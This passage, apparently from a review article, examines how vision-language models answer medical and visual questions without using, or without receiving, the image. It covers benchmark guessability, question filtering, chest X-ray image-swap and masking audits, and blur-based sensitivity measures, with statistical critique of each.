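These models all date from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes no missing-image test among its baseline safety evaluations. It reports that GPT-5.4 asked for further context much less often than GPT-5.2 on a benchmark of health conversations, which is a related but different weakness. The mirage rates of current models are unknown. Two searches in October 2026 found no Phantom-0 or similar results for models released since mid-2026, though developers' latest system cards could contain some.

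### When software loses the image

Phantom-0 simulates a fault that can occur in ordinary software. Suppose a clinic's program is meant to send a model an X-ray and a standard question about fluid through the API. If the image upload fails and the program does not check, it sends only the text, possibly with a line stating that there is one attachment. The model returns a report in the usual format, and a second program files it or passes it to another model that drafts a letter to the patient. A user in a chat window might notice that the picture was missing, but no person is watching this exchange. Asadi and colleagues describe the same failure in systems where several models work in sequence and one step drops the image.

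The Decoder points out that it is hard to verify in such software that the image arrived. A program can easily catch the simplest case by counting the images in a request before sending it and stopping if there are none, but a blank file or another patient's X-ray would pass that check.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, handle these harder cases by checking the input before releasing the answer. Across 14 models and 19,004 samples, they found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. These figures are not directly comparable with Phantom-0's because the tests included unrelated, blank and noisy images. Their detector uses a separate CLIP model to measure how well the parts of the image match the question. Withholding answers when the match was poor cut the rate to 7.5%, and combining the detector with other methods cut it to between 5.9% and 7.2%. The detector can flag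 an X-ray that doesn't match the question, but because it examines only the question and the image, it cannot tell whether the model used a matching one.

Another approach is to train the model to decline. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that this eliminated mirages on blank images. The remaining mirages occurred when the model received a real image of the right kind but not the one in question. The trained model also sometimes declined to answer when the image was valid. That pattern is plausible because another patient's X-ray resembles the right one much more than a blank square does.

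A third safeguard is to ask the model the same question with and without the image and treat matching answers as suspect. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study in which software coordinating several heart-diagnosis models used such comparisons along with rephrased questions. This combination reduced the system's mirage rate to zero without reducing its diagnostic accuracy. The result comes from the same group. Answers can also match because the X-ray supports the answer that the text alone suggests.

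### Benchmark scores without the images

A missing image need not lower a score by much. Asadi and colleagues gave four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) the questions from six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks are medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions). The others are MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, and two video benchmarks. The researchers summarised the results as a ratio:

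mirage-score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The average for each model was between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. The prompts for at least three of the benchmarks required the model to select exactly one answer, so these scores measure how well a model can guess, not whether it would decline to answer if allowed.

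The mirage-score does not correct for lucky guesses. If a model scores 70% on yes/no questions with images and 50% without them, its mirage-score is 50/70, or 71%, although its answers without images are no better than coin flips. Subtracting the 50% chance score from both accuracies, as in the correction that *Same Reward, Different Skills* uses, gives (50 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0. The correction matters less when the two accuracies are nearly equal. A fall from 70% to 69.3% gives a mirage-score of 99% before correction and 96.5% after it.

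The study also reports how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, so the correction can be applied to real results. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options per question, so random guessing would get 20% right on average. The study describes MMMU-Pro as having four options, which would make it 25%.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage-score | Corrected for chance |
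| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
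| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept roughly half of their above-chance accuracy without images, and Gemini 3 Pro kept between a quarter and just over a third. These shares are still large for benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of visual ability, but much smaller than 70% to 80%.

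Two rows of the table also conflict with a claim in the study. Asadi and colleagues write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them. This would mean that every mirage-score is above 50%, but Gemini 3 Pro falls below that on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from a separate run of the experiment. On the 430 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD, the claim would mean little even if true, because random guessing gives 50% accuracy and images can then add at most another 50 points.

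The Decoder describes the remaining 20% to 30% as the part of performance that the image contributed, but that doesn't follow, even without the problem of chance. A model could score 100% by reading every image perfectly and still be able to guess 75% of the answers from the questions alone. Its mirage-score would be 75%, even though it may have based every answer on the images when it had them. The ratio measures how guessable the questions are for a given model, not how the model reached its answers when it had the images.

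### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues went further and trained a model that cannot take images at all. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA with the X-rays removed. ReXVQA contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four American health systems. On a private test set, the "super-guesser" scored higher than all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

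Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions in its original training. It also could not have learned the test answers during fine-tuning, because the test set is private. But a private test set does not remove patterns that the training and test questions share, such as which findings tend to be the right option when they appear beside certain others. The question-only network of 2015 had the same kind of advantage when it did better than people who could not see the photographs.

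The comparison is unequal because the super-guesser was fine-tuned on 100,000 questions from the same source, whereas the radiologists relied on general training and the X-rays. The result is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA does not require the ability to read an X-ray, but much weaker evidence about how the leading vision-language models reach their answers, since none of them was fine-tuned in the same way for this experiment.

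### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without an image, benchmark builders often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess-mode" with "mirage-mode", in which the model gets the same question without the image and isn't told that it is missing. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess-mode on all three benchmarks tested. Its accuracy was higher in mirage-mode for 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subject categories, higher in guess-mode for five, and tied for two. If each of the 28 untied categories were an independent coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 1,100 trials.

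The researchers suggest that in guess-mode the model reasons cautiously from obvious clues in the question, while in mirage-mode it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. Consistent with this, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. The name contains no information about biology or medicine, but it could help a model use patterns learned from published copies of the questions.

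A simpler explanation is that the drop comes from what the guess-mode prompt adds. It tells the model that the image is missing and asks for a guess and a written reason, and any of these could change how the model reasons. The experiment used one model and one wording. Testing several phrasings of the same instruction would show whether the drop comes from acknowledging the missing image or from something else in the prompt. Asadi and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as an inference that needs further testing.

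Under either explanation, a benchmark builder who removes only the questions that a model answers in guess-mode will leave in some that the model can answer from the text under an ordinary prompt.

### Filtering the questions: B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a chosen group of models. Each model first answers the whole benchmark in mirage-mode. The researchers then discard every question that at least one model got right, and test all the models, with images, on the rest. An optional further step trains a text-only model to find and remove more guessable questions, but they did not use it.

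With three models, the filter removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The accuracies below are all with images, before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
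| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The filter also discards questions that are guessed correctly by chance, so this result does not mean that three quarters of the questions can be answered from text. Suppose every question in a benchmark required the image and had five options. Three independent random guessers would all get a given question wrong with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, so the filter would discard about 49% of the questions. With four options it would discard 58%, and with yes/no questions 87.5%.

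The overlap between the models suggests that luck mattered in practice too. If the three models' correct answers on MicroVQA had been statistically independent, the filter would have removed 79% of the questions, and it removed 77%. So a question that one model answered correctly without the image was hardly more likely to be answered correctly by the others. The models overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where the filter removed 74% and 75% of the questions, compared with the 82% and 85% expected under independence.

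The filter also lowers scores in a way that has little to do with vision. A model that ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same question would score zero on the filtered benchmark, because the filter has removed every question it gets right. Random guessing would still score 20% on MicroVQA. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, which is below chance. This could happen if it often gave the same wrong answer with the image as without it. The remaining questions tend to be ones whose answers go against the models' text priors, which makes them harder than typical questions that need an image.

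Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering, since adding another model would change which questions remain. They report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. The gaps between them after filtering are about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro, which are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

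### Being able to guess and ignoring the image

None of these measures shows what a model does when it has the image. Asadi and colleagues write, "We do not claim that models never use images", and in their tests Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA more than doubled when it received them. They conclude that current evaluations often can't distinguish visual understanding from good guessing. They add that a model should still ask for the missing image, however well it could guess.

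The study also suggests comparing a model's overall spread of responses to a type of question with and without images, and states that a system whose responses do not shift is by definition not basing its reasoning on the image. The chest X-ray question is a counterexample. Suppose 20% of patients have fluid around the lung, and a model answers "yes" 20% of the time without an X-ray. If it reads every X-ray correctly when given one, it will also answer "yes" for 20% of patients. The overall spread is the same, even though every answer now depends on the X-ray. We should expect this under Bayes' rule, because a well-calibrated reader's probabilities, averaged over all patients, equal the prior.

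Comparing answers patient by patient avoids that problem, but matching answers remain ambiguous. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a mirage cannot be detected from the output alone when the image is present. It therefore trains its probes of a model's internal activations on proxy labels, based on comparing responses with and without the image. A more direct test keeps an X-ray in the input and changes what it shows.

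## Swapping and masking images: an audit on chest radiographs

Lotfinia and colleagues built their audit of chest radiographs (X-rays) around two swaps. In both, they kept the question and replaced the film with another patient's. The answer should stay the same if the new film shows the same thing as the original, and change if it shows the opposite. They also hid parts of the film, removed it altogether, and gave some of the altered films to radiologists.

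The audit changed during 2026. The abstract that Lotfinia and colleagues posted in June describes nine systems and only the first kind of swap. The latest version covers eight systems, and its main test of image use is the second kind of swap, in which the replacement image shows the opposite finding.

### The systems and the questions

The audit has 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Most of them (1,852) name a finding, as in "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?", and ask for a one-word answer. Of these, 452 come from MS-CXR, a dataset in which radiologists drew boxes around the evidence, so the finding is always present. The other 1,400 come from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of hospital X-rays. They cover 13 findings, with 50 films that show each finding and 50 that don't, plus 100 normal films. The remaining 696 questions ask whether a sentence from a report describes the film, and 576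 of those sentences contain a deliberate error.

Five of the eight systems are vision-language models. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B are general-purpose, while MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B are medical. Two more systems, MedGemma-27B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, receive only the question and show how far text alone can go. (MedGemma-27B can take images, but the researchers gave it none.)

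The eighth system is a vision-only reference that receives the film but not the question. It consists of an image encoder, RAD-DINO, and a small classifier for each finding that turns the encoder's output into "yes" or "no". Its answers cannot depend on the wording of a question, although they may reflect how common each finding was in the training data.

### Counting answers before and after a swap

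Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly with the original films. The researchers first replace each film with another patient's film that has the same label. If the original showed fluid around the lung, so does the replacement, so the correct answer stays the same. If the model keeps 80 of its answers, it has what the researchers call an unrelated-image answer rate of 80%.

Next, they replace each original film with one that has the opposite label, which reverses the correct answer. The opposite-label flip rate is the share of answers the model changes after the swap. If it changes 50 of its 100 answers, the rate is 50%.

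Those 50 changes look like evidence that the model uses the film, but it also changed 20 answers in the first swap, when the correct answer had not changed. Subtracting them gives the swap specificity premium, or swap premium for short:

swap premium = share changed (opposite label) − share changed (same label) = 50 − 20 = 30 points

The table compares this model with three simpler ones.

| Hypothetical model | Kept, same label | Changed, opposite label | Swap premium |
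| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads every film correctly | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| The model in the example | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 0% | 0 |

On the replacement films, the premium equals sensitivity (the percentage of films with a finding that a reader calls positive) plus specificity (the percentage of films without it that a reader calls negative) minus 100. This is because each question has one replacement film with the finding and one without, and a system that keeps a correct answer in the first swap, or changes it in the second, is right about the replacement. A system that gives the same answer for every film scores zero, even if that answer is correct for most of the question set.

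Some swap tests don't control for the label. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of how rewording a question affects medical models, gives the model a different patient's image and records whether the answer changes. It treats frequent changes as a sign that the model attends to visual content. By this measure, the random model in the table would appear to use images.

### Three groups of systems

Lotfinia and colleagues set their rule for classifying the systems before running the opposite-label swap. A system "uses the image" if the 95% confidence interval of its premium lies above zero. It "ignores the image" if none of its correct answers change under either swap. Any other system is "unstable".

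| System | Group | Kept, same label | Changed, opposite label | Swap premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision-only reference | Uses image | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Uses image | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Uses image | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Uses image | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Unstable | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Ignores image | 100% | 0% | 0 |
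| Both text-only controls | Ignores image | 100% | 0% | 0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B received every film and answered "yes" whenever it gave an answer, so it showed zero grounding for this sample and wording. The text-only controls also have zero grounding by design, because swapping the images doesn't change their input.

Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its correct answers almost as often when the swapped-in film had the same label (13.6%) as when it had the opposite label (15.0%). The difference between these rates, its premium, is 1.4 points (95% interval −1.0 to 3.9), so the audit found no good evidence that the model's answers depend on the finding. The film does affect some of them, and this is therefore a case of an image causing answers without supporting them.

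The remaining four systems use the image, but they kept between 40% and 52% of their correct answers when the film was swapped for one whose correct answer was the opposite. Results varied widely by finding. All four changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but three of the four changed only 2.3% to 5.7% on atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung).

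Starting from correct answers makes such cases look stable. If a model answers "yes" to atelectasis whatever the film shows, all its correct answers come from patients who have it. It then keeps all of these answers under the same-label swap and changes none under the opposite-label swap. This helps explain why the four systems did so much better on the same-label swap. It is also why the premium is more informative than either rate alone.

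A positive premium still doesn't show which part of the film mattered. The researchers matched the replacements only on the finding in question, so the replacements could also differ from the original in the patient's other diseases, the visible tubes and devices, or how the hospital took the film. On the 680 questions where both replacements had the same view as the original, the four systems' premiums ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 overall. Differences in view may therefore explain some of the effect, but not all of it.

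The models fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a dataset from a different hospital. The four image users had premiums of 26.3 to 51.5, and Mistral-Small-4-119B had a premium of 0.8.

### Accuracy without the film

Accuracy would not have revealed these groups. On all 2,548 questions, the text-only MedGemma-27B scored 55.3%, more than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) or Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%), both of which were given the radiographs. Gemma-4-26B had the highest score, 68.8%, among the systems that answered every type of question.

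MedGemma-27B answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings, and it did best where this tendency happened to match the data. On the MS-CXR questions, where "yes" is always correct, it scored 91.8%, and it beat Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 points on those that both models answered. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, where "no" is correct slightly more often than "yes", it scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% for always answering "no".

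Balanced accuracy removes most of this advantage by averaging sensitivity and specificity, so any constant answer scores 50%. On the 1,976 questions whose answer depends on the film, the control, MedGemma-27B, had a balanced accuracy of 53.0%. The three vision-language models that use the image scored between 57.4% and 63.4%. On shared questions, their lead over the control was statistically clear but small, from 4.6 to 10.4 points, and came mainly from the questions about findings. When the task was to spot errors in report sentences, the balanced accuracy of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B did not differ significantly from that of the control.

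### What removing the image measures

The audit also repeats the older kind of test, which removes the film. The researchers replaced every film with the same square of random noise in one run and with the same photograph of a cat in another. When the three vision-language models that use the image answered a question about a finding, they always answered "no". Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, and for 1,562 of the questions with the cat it responded, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

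A model that answers "no" to every question scores 0% on the MS-CXR questions, 53.6% on the MIMIC-CXR questions and 40.5% on the two sets combined. These scores would suggest very different degrees of reliance on the image, although the model behaves identically each time, because they depend on its default answer and on how many patients have the finding. Answering "no" may also be correct, since a photograph of a cat shows no pneumonia. Lotfinia and colleagues note that this test cannot distinguish a system that finds no evidence from one that recognises that the picture is not an X-ray.

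Sending no image has a similar problem. Qwen3-VL-32B still gave the same answer on 64.3% of the questions about findings that it had answered correctly with the image, whereas Gemma-4-26B declined them all. Removing the image therefore makes Gemma look far more dependent on it than Qwen, although the two look similar under the opposite-label swap.

In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) took 60 questions from an Italian medical licensing exam, chosen because they required the image, and replaced each image with a blank placeholder. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 27.9% and that of three other models by 2.4% to 8.5%. GPT-4o may have relied more on the images, but it may also have been worse at guessing from the written case history, or less likely to guess.

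### Hiding the marked region

The swaps change the whole film. To test whether an answer depends on the right part of it, the researchers blacked out the area a radiologist had boxed on each of the 452 MS-CXR films. If a model correctly answers "yes" on 100 of these films and 30 of those answers change when the area is blacked out, it has what the researchers call a causal grounding rate of 30%. "Masking rate" is a more neutral name, because a black rectangle is unusual on an X-ray and could change an answer for that reason alone.

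The researchers therefore also placed a control mask, a rectangle of the same size, somewhere else on the image. If the control mask changes 10 of the 100 answers, the net masking rate is 30 − 10 = 20 points. In one version, the control mask went in the corner farthest from the box, where there is often little to hide. In the other, it went, where possible, in the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The mirrored position is a fairer comparison because it covers similar anatomy, but if a disease affects both lungs, the control mask may hide real evidence too.

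| System | Swap premium | Masking rate | Net of corner mask | Net of matched mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision-only reference | 41.8 | 6.3% | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 30.9 | 29.8% | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 29.6 | 33.5% | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 22.7 | 17.5% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 1.4 | 40.0% | −4.0 | −8.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Mistral-Small-4-119B, the unstable system, has the highest raw masking rate. But it gave only 25 correct answers on these films, and masking elsewhere changed at least as many of them as masking the marked region did. For all four systems that use the images, hiding the marked region changed more answers than hiding another region, but the difference is small for Qwen3-VL-32B and for the vision-only reference.

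Masking rates also varied by finding, and differently for each model. For an enlarged heart, the rate was 48.0% for Gemma-4-26B and 3.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. For fluid around the lung, it was 5.9% for Gemma and 25.0% for Qwen. Gemma's rate was much higher on standard films (72.1%) than on those taken from front to back (21.0%), which mostly come from portable machines at the bedsides of sicker patients. This comparison does not adjust for the different mixes of findings in the two kinds of film.

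### Why the two rankings disagree

The vision-only reference has the highest swap premium of any system and the lowest masking rate of the four image users. It receives only the film, so its low masking rate cannot mean that it relies on the question. The low rate also isn't due to it having answered easier films correctly, because its rate was even lower, at 2.4%, on the 290 films that all four image users got right.

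Some of the evidence for a finding probably lies outside its box. A diffuse disease can affect large parts of both lungs, and the classifier may also respond to devices or other diseases that tend to accompany the finding. MS-CXR sometimes marks one finding with several boxes, and the mask covers only one of them, but the reference's rate was still only 7.4% on films with a single box.

Each system's default answer may also affect its masking rate. Every correct answer on these films is "yes" and non-answers don't count, so the rate includes only changes from "yes" to "no". The vision-language models tended to answer "no" when given an unfamiliar picture, whereas the vision-only reference answered "yes" to 76.6% of the questions with noise and 84.0% of those with the cat. A rectangle that makes a film look odd could therefore raise the masking rates of the vision-language models without raising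 that of the reference. The control masks correct for part of this effect, but the audit doesn't measure how much remains.

The reference's high premium may be inflated because its classifiers had trained on most of the replacement films, including 1,513 of the 1,852 that the researchers used in the opposite-label swap. But there is little sign that this helped. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, the reference's balanced accuracy was lower on original films from its training data (61.9%) than on other original films (66.9%).

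It would be a mistake to combine the two measures into one grounding score. A simple average of swap premium and masking rate would give the vision-only reference 24 and Gemma-4-26B 30, ranking a system that has only the film below one that can also guess from the question. The measures answer different questions, and the same result can have more than one cause:

| Change to the input | What a changed answer can mean | What an unchanged answer can mean |
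| --- | --- | --- |
| Film removed | The film mattered, or the model has a default for missing films | The model ignored the film, or could guess what it showed |
| Film with the same label | Something other than the finding affected the answer | The model read both films correctly, or neither |
| Film with the opposite label | The finding mattered, or something that accompanies it | The model missed the finding, or its text prior outweighed it |
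| Marked region hidden | The region mattered, or the black rectangle did | Enough evidence remained elsewhere, or the model ignored the film |

The measures agree only on zero use, as with LLaVA-Med-7B, which changed no correct answer under any of them. A system that uses the film can have a high swap premium while relying on the wrong content, or a low masking rate while relying on the right content. Showing primary use would require evidence that answers follow the finding and that they do so because of the finding itself.

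### Confidence is no guide

If models were more confident in answers that depended on the evidence, a user could treat low confidence as a warning. Lotfinia and colleagues split each system's correct answers on the MS-CXR films into those that changed when the box was masked and those that did not, then compared the average probability the system had given to each group.

| System | Answers that changed | Answers that stayed the same |
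| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| Vision-only reference | 68.7% | 91.2% |

Confidence was lower for answers that depended on the marked region, but the researchers did not test the differences statistically.

Differences in confidence can explain this pattern without two ways of answering. A probability of 68.7% is a log-odds of 0.79, so losing slightly more than that much evidence turns "yes" into "no". At 91.2%, the log-odds are 2.34, and the same loss leaves the answer unchanged. Even if the mask removed equal evidence from every film, the less confident answers would be the ones to change. The split between "grounded" and "ungrounded" answers therefore partly measures how close each answer's probability was to 50%. Comparing how far the mask shifts the log-odds would avoid this problem.

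High confidence did not guarantee a correct answer either: Gemma-4-26B's confidence averaged 94.0% when it was wrong. The June abstract included the claim that confidence could flag ungrounded answers from models that use the image, but the latest version does not.

### Radiologists with the same films

Two radiologists answered the same questions about 200 films, half with the finding and half without. One scored 86.0% and the other 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. Each system was significantly less accurate than each radiologist. The three vision-language models that use the image wrongly answered "yes" on 40% to 46% of the films without the finding.

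These scores also help in judging the swap premiums. The premium is sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, which can also be calculated from the radiologists' answers to the original films. It is 72 for one radiologist and 64 for the other, compared with 46 for the vision-only reference, the best system in this comparison. Even experts fall well short of 100 because the films are hard to read and the labels contain errors, so a premium of 30 is closer to expert performance than it looks, though still far below it.

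The radiologists also answered questions about the masked films that showed the finding. In the table, A is the radiologist who scored 86.0%.

| Reader | Accuracy | Masking rate | Masking rate, accurate boxes only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist A | 86.0% | 38.4% | 62.2% |
| Radiologist B | 82.0% | 13.3% | 24.4% |
| Vision-language models that use the image | 65.0–71.5% | 20.5–27.7% | 18.9–35.9% |

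Radiologist B kept nearly 87% of the correct "yes" answers when the supposed evidence was blacked out. On a second set of 80 harder films, B got 47 right and kept all 47 answers after masking, for a masking rate of zero. B was clearly looking at the films, so even a masking rate of zero does not show that a reader ignores the image. Distinguishing B from LLaVA-Med-7B requires swapping the images.

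The boxes are one reason for the low rates. Radiologist A judged that only 50 of the 100 boxes covered the main location of the finding, and both radiologists had higher masking rates on those 50. Another reason is that the readers had instructions to give their best judgment from the rest of the film if a rectangle covered what they needed, so their rates partly measure how much evidence lay outside the box. Rectangles also appeared only on films with the finding. The readers weren't told this, but they could have noticed and used it.

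The vision-language models' masking rates fall between those of the two radiologists, but this doesn't mean that the models read films in a similar way. A radiologist may keep an answer because the disease is visible elsewhere in the lung, while a model may keep it because it usually answers "yes" to that question. The radiologists' rates differ by a factor of almost three, so they can't serve as a target for the models. They do show that a competent reader need not change most answers when the boxed region is masked.

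An unbalanced test also distorts comparisons with people. Every patient in the harder set had the finding, so LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by saying "yes" to each question it answered, while three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. The June abstract reported that a text-only model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist's. On the balanced set in the latest version, both text-only controls trail both radiologists by about 30 points or more.

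### Limits of the audit

Lotfinia and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Software extracted the labels from written reports, and no one checked them against the films. The models received films at 224 by 224 pixels, whereas the radiologists had 512 by 512. Rerunning 100 masked films at the higher resolution did not change the ranking of the vision-language models, but the swaps were tested only at the lower resolution. The masks and noise are unlike anything in ordinary practice, and the researchers suggest editing films so that only the finding changes. This would also remove the other differences between patients that complicate the swaps.

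The results apply to particular versions of eight open models and to one main wording of the questions. With a shorter wording, LLaVA-Med-7B answered only 1.5% of the MS-CXR questions, and the audit's software extracted those answers from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number". The audit excludes closed commercial systems because the confidence analysis needed token probabilities. Swapping images requires only the model's answers, so anyone with access to a closed system could run the swaps on it.

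Another limit is that the models received a question and a film but no information about the patient. In a hospital, a model might also have a written report. Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Modalens*, tested how a report affects MedGemma-27B's answers, this time with images. They replaced each of 3,199 films with another, usually from the same patient, and asked 14 questions about each. The swap changed 20.94% of the answers when the model didn't have the original report and 4.26% when it did. In a version with a slightly different prompt, the model with the report changed its answer about as often when the label changed (4.30%) as when it didn't (4.81%).

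Part of this drop is expected, because a report that states the answer acts like a strong text prior. But if the model gave the film a constant weight, the swap should still shift the log-odds by the same amount. Instead, the average shift fell from 2.31 to 0.69. The model appears to have given the film less weight when the report stated the answer, which resembles opportunistic use.

This could still be reasonable, because a film adds little to a report that describes it accurately, and a careful reader would also give it less weight. It is harder to defend when there is reason to doubt the report. In a separate test with one question per film, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues warned the model that the report might be wrong and might not describe the image. After the swap, 1.50% of answers changed with the warning and 1.22% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

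## Image use that varies from question to question

In the chest X-ray audit, the models that used the film used it much more for pneumonia than for a partly collapsed lung. Four studies from 2026 report similar unevenness in answers about everyday photographs, charts and diagrams. The cause of the unevenness is harder to establish, because an answer can stay the same after the image is damaged for several reasons. The model may not use the damaged part, enough of that part may still be recognisable, or the model may have been very confident to begin with.

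### An index of visual sensitivity

The blur test described earlier, by Zhang, depends on finding the object that the question is about. Software picked out the main noun in the question, located the object in the image and traced its outline, and the blur covered the object plus a margin of four pixels. The Visual Sensitivity Index measures how far the blur moved the probabilities of the model's next token. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

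index = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability of token t with the clear image, q(t) is its probability with the blurred one, and the sum runs over the 50 most probable tokens. An index of zero means nothing changed. Zhang counts an answer as insensitive if the index is below 0.05.

Suppose the question is "Is there a spoon in the image?" and the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". If blurring the spoon lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 75%, the index is

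0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.75) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.25) = 0.164 − 0.092 = 0.072

so this answer counts as sensitive. The table gives the result for other starting points. In the first four rows, the blur removes the same amount of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1.

| "Yes" with clear image | "Yes" with blurred object | Index | Counts as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 33.3% | 0.148 | Sensitive |
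| 90% | 75.0% | 0.072 | Sensitive |
| 95% | 86.4% | 0.040 | Insensitive |
| 99% | 97.1% | 0.009 | Insensitive |
| 52% | 48.0% | 0.003 | Insensitive |

The index therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as its use of the image. At 99% confidence, the blur could remove evidence favoring the answer by 8 to 1, and the answer would still count as insensitive. In the last row, the answer changes from "yes" to "no" but the index hardly moves. A low index does not mean zero grounding, because a model that gave every image the same weight would still have low indices wherever it was confident.

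### What the blur changed

Zhang used three benchmarks. POPE has questions about whether an object is present, MMVP has questions about basic visual features, and HallusionBench includes charts, diagrams and visual illusions. The share of answers below the cutoff ranged from 40% to 97% across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. It was usually lowest on POPE and highest on HallusionBench, where blurring one part of a chart may remove little of the information needed to answer the question.

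Blurring the whole picture affected answers far more than blurring only the object. In a check on 200 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% of answers fell below the cutoff when the blur covered only the object, and 6.0% when it covered everything. The median index rose from 0.09 to 2.78. If the model was almost certain of its answer, an index of 2.78 means the answer's probability fell to about 6%. The model evidently used something in nearly every image, though often not the part the question was about. The check covers only one model, and a completely blurred picture is unusual enough to change an answer for that reason alone.

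Zhang tested whether the indices had more than one peak and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.99 for the regional blur). If models either used an image or ignored it, the indices might form two groups, one near zero and one well above it. The cutoff of 0.05 is therefore a convenience, and the headline percentages depend on it. In the same 200 questions, a cutoff of 0.01 would have reduced the insensitive share from 41.5% to 24.5%.

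The lack of a gap is consistent with a continuum, in which the queried object matters a little more for one question than for the next, but it doesn't prove the continuum exists. There could still be two groups of answers. Those that ignored the object would cluster near zero, while those that used it could spread too widely to form a second peak that the test could detect.

The average rank correlation between models on which questions were insensitive was 0.40. Agreement was stronger on POPE (0.55) than on MMVP (0.34) or HallusionBench (0.32), and stronger between models from the same family (0.51) than between unrelated ones (0.37). An average correlation of 0.40 is too weak to support Zhang's conclusion that insensitivity is a property of samples and not of models, because it means one model's ranking accounts for only about 16% of the variation in another's.

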